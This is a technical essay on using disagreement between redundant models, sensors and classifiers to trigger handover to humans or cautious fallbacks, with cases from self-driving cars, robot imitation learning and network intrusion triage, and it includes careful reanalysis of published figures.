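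A simpler approach keeps one model and alters its input. Redundant computers in safety-critical systems normally have to produce identical bits, but a detector's outputs can differ and still be correct. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) therefore compares the meaning of the outputs. The accompanying tool, *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), runs a detector on two or three versions of an image, such as the original, a mirror image and a copy shifted by five pixels. It reverses the mirroring or shift, then merges the detections by voting, averaging or taking the highest confidence. It also puts cars, buses, motorbikes and trucks into one class, "vehicle", because the decision to brake rarely depends on the type of vehicle.

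Altered copies of an input can expose a hardware fault or a detection that barely passed the confidence threshold, but they are less likely to expose a gap in the model's training because the same model processes every copy. Identical copies of a network can reveal only hardware faults, so *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) tested two dissimilar networks and added "undecided" as a possible result. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* targets only hardware faults. It divides successive sensor readings between two copies of the driving software, whose decisions should stay close because the road changes little from one moment to the next.

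*ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a method that alters each detected object and measures how much the detector's score varies. This may reveal a doubtful detection, but the method has nothing to alter if the detector missed a pedestrian.

Another proposal is to have several checks vote on whether to trust a model's output. Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024), in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, worry about overconfident models that "fail silently". Their voter would combine checks for problems such as unfamiliar input, uncertainty and tampering. They don't count some popular checks as separate votes because those checks all rely on the softmax, the step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. They hope that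 using different formulas will make the remaining checks diverse. The geometry mistakes that separately written programs shared are a reason to test whether it does.

### When radar or lidar contradicts the camera

Different types of sensor should share fewer errors than different models using the same camera. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar with radio waves. Tesla nevertheless dropped radar and has never relied on lidar in its production cars. In August 2025 Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a post that Teslarati reproduced. He said this ambiguity adds risk and that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. According to Electrek (2025), Tesla's engineers had reportedly tried to persuade him to keep radar.

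Musk also said this conflict was why the cars of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began at Google, could not drive on highways. Futurism replied that Waymo had been testing on highways around Phoenix since 2024, though with an employee behind the wheel and no paying customers. Musk's claim about highways no longer holds. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, in cities and on a growing network of freeways.

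Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a combination of sensor types indispensable. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, is more measured in Pplware's *Waymo revela o erro que está a impedir a Tesla*. He grants that people drive with their eyes alone and considers cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance, but he expects the safety of a camera-only driverless car to level off too early. One of his examples is a dust storm in Phoenix, where the camera image was almost blank but the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside.

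The dust storm is a partial answer to Musk's question. As with the missile-warning radars, a sensor's failure to detect an object is evidence that the object isn't there only if the sensor could have detected it. For a camera, software can use the light, the weather and the state of the lens to estimate whether it could.

In clear weather the conflict is harder to resolve. A radar may report something solid ahead, such as a metal sign over the road, while the camera shows an open lane. The right rule depends on which action the designer regards as dangerous. One report of an obstacle should be enough to block driving on, but both sensors should have to report one before the car brakes suddenly at speed. Suppose each sensor, independently, reports a phantom obstacle once in 1,000 miles and misses one real obstacle in 1,000. A car that brakes for either sensor will make about two false stops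 per 1,000 miles and miss one obstacle in a million, while one that waits for both will make almost no false stops but miss two obstacles in 1,000.

Musk is right that a second sensor can add false stops under the first rule, but removing radar did not end them. Tesla began building the Model 3 and Model Y without radar in 2021. In February 2022, the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into those models after 354 complaints in nine months about braking for no apparent reason. It is unclear from the complaints whether false braking became more or less frequent, and some of the cars under investigation still had radar.

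Efforts to prevent false stops have contributed to deaths. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white truck trailer that was crossing a road in Florida. Pitale and colleagues describe how the vision system failed to recognise the trailer against a bright sky. The car also had radar, but Musk said at the time that the radar ignored anything that looked like an overhead sign, to avoid false braking.

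Pitale and colleagues also blame overconfidence for the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, instead described software that kept changing its classification of the woman and never predicted her path correctly, although the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. When the software did identify an emergency, it waited one second before braking, a delay that Uber had added because of false alarms. The human operator was not watching the road. A persistence rule like this delay makes a noisy trigger tolerable, but here it used up most of the time left to brake.

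This evidence doesn't settle whether lidar and radar make a car safer overall. Waymo's mileage is good evidence that software can manage conflicts between sensors well enough for a large taxi service, but it can't isolate the effect of the sensors because Waymo's cars also differ from Tesla's in their software and in where they drive. A fair test would run the same car with and without the extra sensors and count both false stops and missed obstacles. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, makes a related case against relying on one large model for the whole task, saying that even the best models hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button.

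### Attackers who want agreement, or a stop

Besides bad weather, a car may face attackers who deliberately choose objects to fool it. In 2021, Cao and colleagues showed in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that a single physical object could escape detection by both sensors at once. Until then, many designers had assumed that combining the two sensors was itself a defence, since a trick that works on a camera should not work on a laser. But detection also depends on the neural networks that interpret the readings, and the same shape can exploit weaknesses in both networks.

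Radar can help against such a shared error because it responds to different properties of the object, and a camera in another position can help too. Software can also compare the scene over time and slow the car if an obstacle vanishes as the car approaches. A simple guard that brakes for any obstruction, like the one Bloomfield and Rushby describe, also protects against unfamiliar objects, but it brings back false stops for steam or a drifting plastic bag.

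An attacker may also want the car to stop. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Wan and colleagues reported in *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) that harmless objects beside the road could make two open-source driving systems stop or give up a manoeuvre unnecessarily. A more sensitive stopping trigger is easier to set off on purpose, and a car stopped in a fast lane is itself a hazard.

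The best defence against an attacker who blinds or contradicts one sensor is a milder response than a full stop. If the car can continue slowly on its remaining sensors, the attacker has less to gain. Dolgov says a leaf on a sensor can bring an autonomous vehicle to a complete halt. When a branch lodged on one Waymo car and the wipers could not remove it, the car used its other sensors to drive back to its depot.

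### Handing over, slowing down and stopping

What happens after a disagreement triggers the safeguard depends on whether anyone is ready to drive. With driver assistance such as Autopilot, the human must watch the road throughout and take over at once. The warning in *Arguing Machines* relied on this, because it was meant to predict disengagements at most five seconds ahead.

More automated systems let the driver look away, so they have to allow more time for the driver to take over. UN Regulation 157, which applies in Europe and Japan but not in the United States, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. When such a car reaches its limits, it must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which normally begins no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt and brakes at no more than 4 metres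 per second squared. After a severe fault, the manoeuvre can begin at once. At 130 km/h, the regulation's top speed, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 while braking, so its remaining sensors must be good enough for it to steer itself for about half a kilometre after something has gone wrong.

The ten seconds are only for problems that can wait. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself.

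A driverless taxi has no driver to ask, so California requires such cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state, on their own when their driving system fails. This can mean stopping in the lane, pulling over or driving on to a safer place. Stopping in the lane is simplest but blocks traffic, perhaps including an ambulance. Pulling over clears the road but requires an accurate picture of the car's surroundings, and the lack of one may be what triggered the fallback.

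A crash in San Francisco shows how this choice can go wrong. A human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car hit her and braked to a stop. Its software then wrongly classified the event as a side collision, which triggered a programmed response to pull over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

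## Groups of neural networks that return control to a human when they differ

The second steering system in *Arguing Machines* was a separately designed network. Training the same design again from a different random start takes less effort, and a group of networks made this way is called an ensemble. Roboticists have used disagreement within ensembles to decide when a learned controller should return control to a human, and to detect when a robot is about to fail.

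### Why the members differ

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match the examples. Engineers usually start each member of an ensemble with different random weights. Many sets of weights fit the same examples about equally well, so each member ends up with a different set. Shuffling the examples, or giving each member a different sample of them, adds to the differences.

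Disagreement among the networks is a rough measure of how unfamiliar an input is. Training pulls their outputs together on inputs close to the training examples, but farther away the outputs depend largely on each network's random starting weights. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) trained ten networks to reproduce a wavy curve from only eight points. The spread of the networks' outputs looked much like the error bars of a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

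### Four disagreement indices

If the members output a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance, the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean. Three members that output angles of 3, 4 and 11 degrees have a mean of 6 and a variance of (9 + 4 + 25)/3, or about 12.7.

If they output labels, the simplest index is the share of members that vote against the majority. This ignores how confident each vote was. When the members give probabilities, the index can use those instead. One option is to average the probabilities and take the entropy of the result. For a yes-or-no question with average probability p,

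H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 bits when the average is certain and 1 bit when it is fifty-fifty. The fourth index, mutual information, subtracts the members' own average entropy:

mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of the members' H.

Suppose three models give the probability that an action is safe as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The entropies of the individual models are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.88 bits, which average 0.61. The mutual information is the difference, 0.27 bits. If all three models give 0.7, the average prediction and each model's prediction have the same entropy, 0.88 bits, so the mutual information is zero.

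| Probability of "safe" from each model | Dissenting votes | Variance | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 1 of 3 | 0.08 | 0.88 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 1 of 3 | 0.009 | 1.00 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 bits | 0 |

Entropy measures both the doubt that all the members share and the disagreement between them, while mutual information measures only the disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition, the average divergence of each member's prediction from the mean prediction. This is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the first row, the dissenting model diverges by 0.49 bits and the other two by 0.17 each, and the average is again 0.27.

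Researchers who want to know where to collect more data prefer mutual information, because more examples can remove disagreement between models but not randomness in the situation itself. A trigger for blocking a dangerous action should probably account for both disagreement and randomness. Three models that each put the probability of safety at 0.7 agree perfectly, but they still predict a 30% chance of harm. The last row is worse if the action is unsafe, because all four indices are close to zero.

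### EnsembleDAgger: doubt and discrepancy

EnsembleDAgger extends DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which trains a controller by imitation. A learner and an expert share control of a machine. The expert's choice of action in each situation they reach is added to the training data, and the learner trains again. Letting the learner act takes the machine into situations the expert would have avoided, which is useful for learning but can be dangerous.

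Menda and colleagues' rule lets the learner act only if it passes two tests:

(learner's mean action − expert's action)² ≤ τ, and variance of the members' actions ≤ χ.

The paper calls the first quantity discrepancy and the second doubt. If either exceeds its limit, the machine receives the expert's action instead of the learner's. The discrepancy test needs the expert's action for comparison, so only the doubt test works once the learner runs without an expert.

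In their first experiment, the learner had to balance a simulated pendulum. The researchers set the limits so that each test, used alone, let the learner act in the same share of all possible states. The doubt test let it act near states in the training data. The discrepancy test let it act in scattered states where its action happened to match the expert's, and these were often dangerous.

In a second pendulum experiment with fixed limits, the doubt test had no failures in 30 repetitions of six training rounds, while the discrepancy test had some failures at both limits tried. But the doubt test also let the learner act in far fewer states, so its better record may be partly due to a stricter limit.

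The researchers then tested an ensemble of five networks on a simulated two-legged runner. When the doubt test and the discrepancy test lowered the combined running score of learner and expert by the same amount, the doubt test trained a better learner. Using both tests lowered the combined score less, but it trained a slightly better learner than the doubt test alone at only one of five settings. All the experts were programs, so these experiments don't show how well a person would cope with the handovers.

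The method assumes that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones, because a careful expert avoids danger. Menda and colleagues point out that this assumption fails at bottlenecks. A robot that carries trays through a narrow doorway has many examples of the doorway, so its networks will agree there, even though a small error would make the robot hit the frame. Menda and colleagues also concede that the doubt test allows an error of any size in a familiar state.

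### Learning the limit from human takeovers

EnsembleDAgger has no method for choosing its limits. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) sets the doubt limit using human takeovers. A person watches the learner drive, takes over on seeing danger, and hands control back once the car is safe. The computer records the ensemble's doubt at each takeover. The limit is the mean of the last quarter of these records, which come from the most fully trained versions of the learner.

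The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the finished controller in states on either side of the limit.

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the limit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 seconds |
| Above the limit | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 seconds |

Doubt clearly separated riskier states from safer ones, and all the starting states were ones the car could plausibly encounter. But the states with low doubt were still far from safe, with a collision about every 1.6 kilometres.

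Kelly and colleagues used the limit to assess the controller and left its use as an automatic gate to future work. Because the limit is an average of values recorded at human takeovers, some of those takeovers, perhaps about half, happened at lower doubt. In those cases the gate would have let the learner continue even though the human saw danger. A designer who cares most about missed dangers could instead set the limit at a low percentile of the recorded values and accept more interruptions.

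### A gate that kept the human out

*CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) tested EnsembleDAgger's rule with a live human. An operator used a hand controller to tilt and move the body of a four-legged robot, which had to scoop up three balls with a net. Early in the runs, the learner kept control while moving wrongly. To regain control, the operator had to exaggerate the commands until they differed enough from the learner's to fail the discrepancy test. The robot then switched abruptly to the exaggerated commands and hit the walls.

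Kobayashi abandoned this condition after one trial because it was too hard on the operator, so there is little evidence about it. The fault was that the rule gave the human control only when an index crossed a limit, and the index could stay low while the robot was doing the wrong thing. HG-DAgger avoids this by letting the person take over at any time. Kobayashi objects that people react late, which matters more for a moving robot than for one picking up a cup.

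CubeDAgger makes three changes. First, it adds a training penalty that keeps the largest difference between a member's action and the expert's below the doubt limit but above zero. Second, it replaces the switch with a weighted blend of the members' actions and the expert's. The expert's command counts for more when it is far from the members' actions, and a member counts for more when it predicts a narrow range of actions. Third, it adds slowly varying noise to the learner's actions so that the learner explores. Rapidly varying noise shook the camera picture so much that the operator got motion sickness.

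In simulations of three robots, CubeDAgger produced controllers that handled disturbances better, and performance during training rarely fell below the expert's worst. On the real robot, a controller trained with half an hour of shared control scooped all three balls in 8 of 15 tests.

A blend is worse for blocking a dangerous action, though, because a bad command from the learner still partly reaches the robot. That is acceptable when tilting a net, but an action such as opening a valve or releasing a payment has no safe halfway point.

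### Ensembles as failure detectors

After deployment, a robot has no expert's action to compare with, so researchers have tested whether the ensemble alone can give warning. Many recent robot controllers use flow matching, which starts with random numbers and turns them, in small steps, into a sequence of actions. Such a controller can learn several good ways to do a task. If two members have both learned to pass an obstacle on either side, one may go left and the other right, and comparing their final actions will show a disagreement even though both routes are good.

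Römer and colleagues therefore compare the direction in which each member would move the same partly formed action. Their index adds up the squared differences between these directions and gives more weight to the later steps, where less noise remains. They ranked ten simulated tasks by this index and by the robot's success rate. For three controllers, the rank correlations between high disagreement and low success were 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44. Measuring disagreement by the distance between final actions instead gave 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12.

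They recorded the index's highest value in each of 10 or 20 successful runs per task and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of those values. This procedure, called conformal prediction, should keep false alarms near 10% as long as new runs resemble the recorded ones. It doesn't limit missed failures, and guarantees about when to defer to a human require further assumptions.

The table compares a two-member ensemble with three signals that need only one controller. "Missed" is the share of failed runs that raised no alarm, and "false" is the share of successful runs that raised one.

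| Signal | Push-T, familiar conditions | LIBERO-Plus, altered scenes | Real robot, new objects in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-member ensemble | 62% missed, 11% false | 8% missed, 34% false | 40% missed, 13% false |
| Entropy of one controller's actions | 77% missed, 14% false | 25% missed, 25% false | 78% missed, 15% false |
| Consistency of its actions over time | 87% missed, 3% false | 35% missed, 25% false | 96% missed, 17% false |
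| Unfamiliar camera images | About 81% missed, 13% false | 1% missed, 63% false | 10% missed, 51% false |

Push-T is a simulation of pushing a T-shaped block into place, and LIBERO-Plus is a simulation that changes the camera position, lighting, layout and other features of household scenes. The signal for unfamiliar images comes from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) and is designed to work without recordings of failures.

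The ensemble gave the best balance of the two errors in all three settings. The image signal caught more failures in the altered scenes and on the real robot, but it also raised an alarm on at least half of the successful runs, because it reacts to anything unfamiliar, such as a bowl of fruit in the background, and unfamiliar things are usually harmless. It was also much faster. On the real robot, its correct alarms came about a seventh of the way through the time allowed, compared with about halfway for the ensemble, which may be too late to stop an arm before it knocks something over. On a measure that also rewards early alarms, the image signal scored 0.64 on the real robot and the ensemble scored 0.58.

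The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the real robot, the ensemble caught 86% of failures in placing a bowl on a plate but only 30% in putting a toy brick in a drawer.

The usefulness of the alarms depends on how often the robot fails. In the real tests it failed in 67 of 152 runs, so most alarms were correct. A robot good enough for routine use might fail once in 100 runs. With the same error rates, those 100 runs would produce about 13 false alarms and catch an average of 0.6 failures, so about 95% of alarms would be false. The alarms did not stop the robot in these tests because the researchers needed to see how each run would end. Nobody has yet measured how an operator in this setting would respond to repeated false alarms.

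Requiring two different signals to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies (2025)* combines a score for unfamiliar observations with one for uncertain actions. When both scores had to cross their thresholds, the detector still predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than when either score was enough. The either-score rule gave earlier warnings, and the paper recommends it where a failure could injure someone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies (2026)* warns that letting any one of several detectors trigger an alarm may increase false alarms.

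### How many members, at what price

Larger groups perform better but need more computing time. When Römer and colleagues used four members instead of two on the real robot, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) rose from 73% to 78%. The extra computing time per decision rose from 89 to 251 milliseconds, on top of the 170 the controller already needs. They also tried replacing the second network with a copy of the first whose weights were altered with random noise, which avoided a second training run and still reached 68% balanced accuracy. In *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), which used ensembles to control simulated laboratory robots, success at handling vials improved with ensemble size up to at least ten members.

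*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to replace the second network with an estimate of how much a controller's actions would vary if its last layer had slightly different weights that also fit the data. On three simulated tasks, the best single-controller methods tested had a balanced accuracy of about 78%, compared with 83% for pairs of separately trained networks. The estimate needs less than 1% of the ensemble's storage, but with one large controller it took 1.85 seconds per decision, which is fast enough for choosing training data but too slow for most moving robots.

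A disagreement index that correctly ranks situations by error is useful even if it doesn't predict the size of the error, because a designer can set the threshold from recorded runs. The threshold will need resetting whenever the scale shifts. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble that predicts how a robot will move, and found that disagreement tracked error even within a single run.

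### Confidently wrong together

Ensemble members differ where the training data are consistent with more than one answer. If the data strongly support a wrong answer, training moves every member towards it, and longer or more careful training only makes them agree more closely. Suppose that in every demonstration the fragile parts happen to go in the red bin. All the members may learn to follow the colour. If they do, then when someone swaps the bins, each member will choose the red one with 99% confidence, as in the last row of the table of indices.

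This is the Eckhardt–Lee problem with even less variety among the versions. Their programmers had different educations and habits, while ensemble members share a design, a training method and usually all their training examples. The Push-T result fits this explanation. The controller failed in 80% of runs under conditions like those in its training, and in most of those failures the two networks never differed enough to raise an alarm. Thresholds set too high could have contributed, but the false alarm rate was close to the intended 10%.

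Members can also make the same error because they receive the same input. In most of Kobayashi's seven failed tests, the net hid the last ball from the camera, and the controller moved as if it had already scooped all three. Every member received the same camera image, so none could respond to the hidden ball.

Shared layers have a similar effect. Kobayashi saved time by giving ten simulated members the same hidden layers, so they differed only in their outputs. If the shared layers discard a detail, no member can react to it. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found this when they made spoken-style instructions for a robot arm vaguer. Estimates based on the last layer's usual inputs hardly changed, but most rose with the vagueness once that layer had direct access to the encoded images and instructions.

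### Training for diversity

One response is to train the members to differ. For continuous outputs, simple algebra shows what this can achieve:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of the members.

Suppose the correct movement is 10 centimetres and two members of the group both output 12. Their average is wrong by 2, but their variance is zero, so a trigger based on disagreement can't detect the error. If training pushes them apart to 11 and 13, the average is still 12, so a controller that follows the average does no better, but the trigger now has a gap of 2 to detect. If the same pressure moves two correct members from 10 and 10 to 9 and 11, the equal gap creates a false alarm. Diversity therefore helps a trigger only if it separates the members more on inputs where they are wrong than on inputs where they are right, and during training nobody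 knows which future inputs those will be.

CubeDAgger's first change is a mild form of this training, since it prevents the members from all matching the expert exactly. In the simulations, adding it to EnsembleDAgger with tight limits produced more robust controllers with little loss of performance. However, Kobayashi measured how well the controllers resisted disturbances, so the results don't show whether their members shared fewer errors. The drawback is that at least one member must stay slightly wrong even on the training data, and the threshold has to be higher if the designer requires more spread there.

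Using models with different designs is a stronger measure. With Nagao and Machida's object detectors, it halved the errors that two models shared but nearly tripled their disagreements. Giving the models different inputs is stronger still. A model with its own camera at the side of Kobayashi's robot might have detected the ball behind the net, but it would also have disagreed with the others whenever something blocked its view.

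## Network intrusion alarms: the errors on which two classifiers agree

Classifiers that work on entirely different principles can make the same mistakes if they learn from the same data. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this with two classifiers that grade network traffic by severity. They designed their system, ARAT (Arbitrated Reasoning Agents for Alarm Triage), for security teams whose analysts cannot examine every alert. The dangerous action is to accept a low grade, because analysts may overlook an attack that is graded too low.

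### How ARAT grades a record

Each record summarises one exchange between computers, and ARAT grades it Normal, Low, Medium or High. The first classifier is a random forest, a set of 500 decision trees that vote on the grade. The second finds the five most similar records in the training data and takes a vote among their grades. Both learned from the same 175,341 records and use the same 30 measurements per record.

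The disagreement index is

c = ½·H + ½·d,

where H is the entropy of the two classifiers' averaged probabilities, and d is 1 if their top grades differ and 0 if they match. ARAT scales both parts to run from 0 to 1. An agreement can therefore never score above 0.5 and a disagreement can never score below it, so the index ranks even a hesitant agreement as less doubtful than any disagreement.

The rules that change a record's treatment use the two parts of the index separately. When the classifiers assign different grades, ARAT takes the more severe one, a cautious default that needs no human and no decision about which classifier is right. When both assign Normal but the entropy exceeds 0.10, ARAT flags the record for an analyst. This threshold is low enough that one non-Normal neighbour out of five crosses it. If all five neighbours are Normal, non-Normal votes from roughly 3 to 6% of the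 forest's trees also cross it, depending on how ARAT scales the entropy. The flag is in effect a second disagreement trigger, which compares the trees and neighbours inside the two classifiers.

McDonnell and colleagues chose 0.10 to match a plausible workload for analysts, and 6.79% of the test records were flagged at that value. Another model estimates the chance that each record's grade is too low, but ARAT uses this estimate only to order the analysts' queue.

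### How often both classifiers were wrong

On 82,332 test records, the forest was wrong 19.3% of the time and the nearest-neighbour classifier 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4% of records, about 3.5 times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.612. When one classifier was wrong, the other was also wrong more than two-thirds of the time. For the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, that figure was about 2%.

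Two wrong classifiers can still trigger a comparison if they choose different wrong grades. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, give a formula for the share of faulty cases that a comparison can catch when there are only two possible answers:

share caught = P(exactly one wrong) ÷ P(at least one wrong).

With four grades, both classifiers can be wrong and still disagree, so these cases also belong in the numerator of the share of faulty cases caught. They added little here, because when both of ARAT's classifiers were wrong, they chose the same wrong grade nearly nine times out of ten. The classifiers chose different grades for 13.75% of records, and at least one was wrong on about 25.6%, so comparing them caught about 54% of faulty cases.

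Some of these shared errors may come from the data, UNSW-NB15, a public collection that mixes real background traffic with artificial attacks. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, inspected it by hand and found some "attacks" that were statistically identical to harmless traffic. They also flagged records as suspect if at least two of their four nearest neighbours belonged to another class, which was true of 52% of the records labelled Fuzzers (attacks that send malformed input) and 57% of those labelled Shellcode (code for taking over a machine). Many Shellcode records overlapped with harmless ones because they were unrelated lookups of internet addresses. Zoghi and Serpen (2021), in *UNSW-NB15 Computer Security Dataset*, had already warned that the classes overlap.

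If a harmless lookup has an attack label, both classifiers will probably grade it Normal, and the test will count their correct answer as an agreed error. If an attack looks exactly like normal traffic in the 30 measurements, no classifier that uses only those measurements can separate the two, so adding a third would not help, though a different source of information, such as a log from the computer under attack, might. Flood and colleagues also found that many records are nearly identical. Near-copies add little new evidence, so the margin of error that McDonnell and colleagues give for the correlation, 0.605 to 0.619, is probably too narrow.

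### What the 90.6% counts

After applying the severity rule, McDonnell and colleagues counted 1,793 dangerous under-gradings, in which the grade was lower than the true severity. The classifiers agreed in 1,625 of these cases (90.6%) and disagreed in the other 168.

The severity rule changes nothing when the classifiers agree, so the 1,625 were there before it acted. It removed 92.8% of the under-gradings made in disagreement, so the remaining 168 are 7.2% of the original number:

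168 ÷ 0.072 ≈ 2,330.

Before the rule, there were therefore about 1,625 + 2,330 = 3,955 under-gradings, and the two classifiers agreed on 1,625 of them, or about 41%. Another published figure supports this total. Averaging the classifiers' probabilities and taking the most likely grade, with no severity rule, under-graded 4.80% of the records, or about 3,952.

Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The two classifiers agree on about two in five of the dangerous errors they would make without safeguards, so disagreement gives no warning of these. The 90.6% is the share of agreed errors among the dangerous errors that remain after a good rule has handled the disagreements. A perfect rule would raise it to 100% without adding any agreed errors, so a high figure can mean that the rule works well. The more useful number for a designer is 1,625 agreed under-gradings in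 82,332 records, or about 2%, which no response to disagreement can reduce.

Of all errors, including grades that were too high, 57.2% occurred when the two classifiers agreed. In most of these errors (8,097 of 9,722), the grade was too high, which wastes attention but does not hide an attack.

### The price of the cautious default

Taking the more severe grade costs accuracy. The published rates give the share of records over-graded at each stage.

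| System | Graded too low | Graded too high | Exactly right | High-severity records recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two classifiers | 4.80% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 51.0% |
| With the severity rule | 2.18% | 18.5% | 79.4% | 74.4% |
| With the rule and the flag | 1.70% | 24.7% | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| CatBoost, a single model | 2.13% | 18.4% | 79.5% | 96.2% |

The severity rule prevented about 2,160 under-gradings and added about 3,350 over-gradings, or roughly three false alarms for every two dangerous errors avoided. This is worthwhile if a missed attack is much worse than an unnecessary check.

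*Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems* (Algaith, Elia and colleagues, 2017) found a similar trade-off in tests of 36 pairs of intrusion detectors against attacks on the databases behind three web applications. When either detector could raise an alarm, so that both had to approve a request (a two-of-two rule), the share of attacks detected rose by about 60% on average and the share of harmless requests passed fell by about 10%. Raising an alarm only when both fired had the opposite effect.

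Algaith and colleagues also found that the best pairs combined different types of detector, such as one that watches the network and one that watches the database. On one application, running the same tool at a second setting alongside its most sensitive one detected no further attacks. The tests used just 45 to 97 harmless actions per application, so they give only a rough idea of how many false alarms a busy network would produce.

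The original intrusion detector in *UNAD+* (2026) had the opposite default, treating a tied vote among its classifiers as harmless traffic. Ties made up 15.1% of its predictions on one dataset and 2.5% on another. The newer version gives better classifiers more votes, which removed the ties but also removed a warning that a trigger could have used.

How much over-grading a team can tolerate depends on how common attacks are. ARAT graded 28% of normal records Low. *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity in signature-based open-source network intrusion detection systems* (Asad, Adhikari and Gashi, 2023) used recorded test traffic that included one day with 456,752 harmless exchanges and 2,216 malicious ones. At ARAT's rate, the harmless exchanges would produce about 128,000 false Low grades. Nobody could review them all, so the cautious default would work only if analysts could safely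 leave most Low grades unreviewed.

McDonnell and colleagues also report an "adjusted accuracy" of 98.3%, which counts any grade that is too high as acceptable. A program that graded every record High would score 100% by that measure.

CatBoost, the single model in the last row of the table, matched the severity rule almost exactly on the first three measures and missed about 16 of the 422 High-severity records, while ARAT missed 108. McDonnell and colleagues say that CatBoost has no queue for analysts and no way to detect shared errors, and that its advantage comes from how it was trained. But a designer could also add an entropy threshold to CatBoost, and McDonnell and colleagues did not test that combination. ARAT's results therefore don't show that a pair of classifiers is safer than one good classifier with the same flag.

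### What the flag catches

Both classifiers called 25,642 records Normal, but 448 of these were attacks. The flag sent 5,590 of the 25,642 records to analysts. According to McDonnell and colleagues, it catches every dangerous under-grading among the records that both classifiers called Normal.

The counts mostly support this. ARAT decided the other 76,742 test records without an analyst and under-graded 1.75% of them, or about 1,343. Subtracting the 448 from the original 1,793 leaves 1,345, which matches within rounding. All the dangerous errors in this group were apparently among the flagged records, and none of the 20,052 records on which the trees and neighbours were nearly unanimous was an attack.

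The final rate of 1.70% is harder to reconcile with the assumption McDonnell and colleagues state, that analysts resolve every flagged record correctly. Such analysts would leave 1,345 under-gradings among the 82,332 records, or 1.63%, whereas 1.70% is about 1,400 records. They would also have raised the share of exactly right grades, but it fell from 79.4% to 73.6%. Both published figures fit if the calculation raised each flagged record only from Normal to Low, which would leave about 55 flagged attacks under-graded because their correct grade is above Low. The difference is small, but the 1.70% may not measure what McDonnell and colleagues say it does.

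Real analysts will make mistakes, and because about 92% of the flagged records were harmless, they could come to assume that any flagged record is harmless. The paper estimates a realistic error rate of 1.70% to 1.75%. That range is too narrow, because the rate would return to 2.18% if analysts wrongly cleared every flagged attack.

"Every dangerous case" also covers only about a quarter of the 1,625 agreed under-gradings. In the other 1,177, both classifiers graded the record Low or Medium when the true grade was more severe. The flag could not catch any of these because it applies only to agreement on Normal. Extending it to uncertain agreement on other grades might help, but it would add reviews, and analysts already had to check about 12 flagged records to find each attack.

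### Do better classifiers hide more errors?

McDonnell and colleagues argue that the blind spot grows as classifiers improve, because more accurate classifiers agree more often and trigger fewer checks. They tested this by comparing a lighter forest with a heavier one. Under-gradings here are counted before the flag is applied.

| | Network, lighter | Network, heavier | Hospital, lighter | Hospital, heavier |
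|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees in the forest | 200 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Forest's accuracy | 80.27% | 80.74% | 48.32% | 48.72% |
| Error correlation | 0.584 | 0.612 | 0.279 | 0.283 |
| Records in disagreement | 15.31% | 13.75% | 45.31% | 44.97% |
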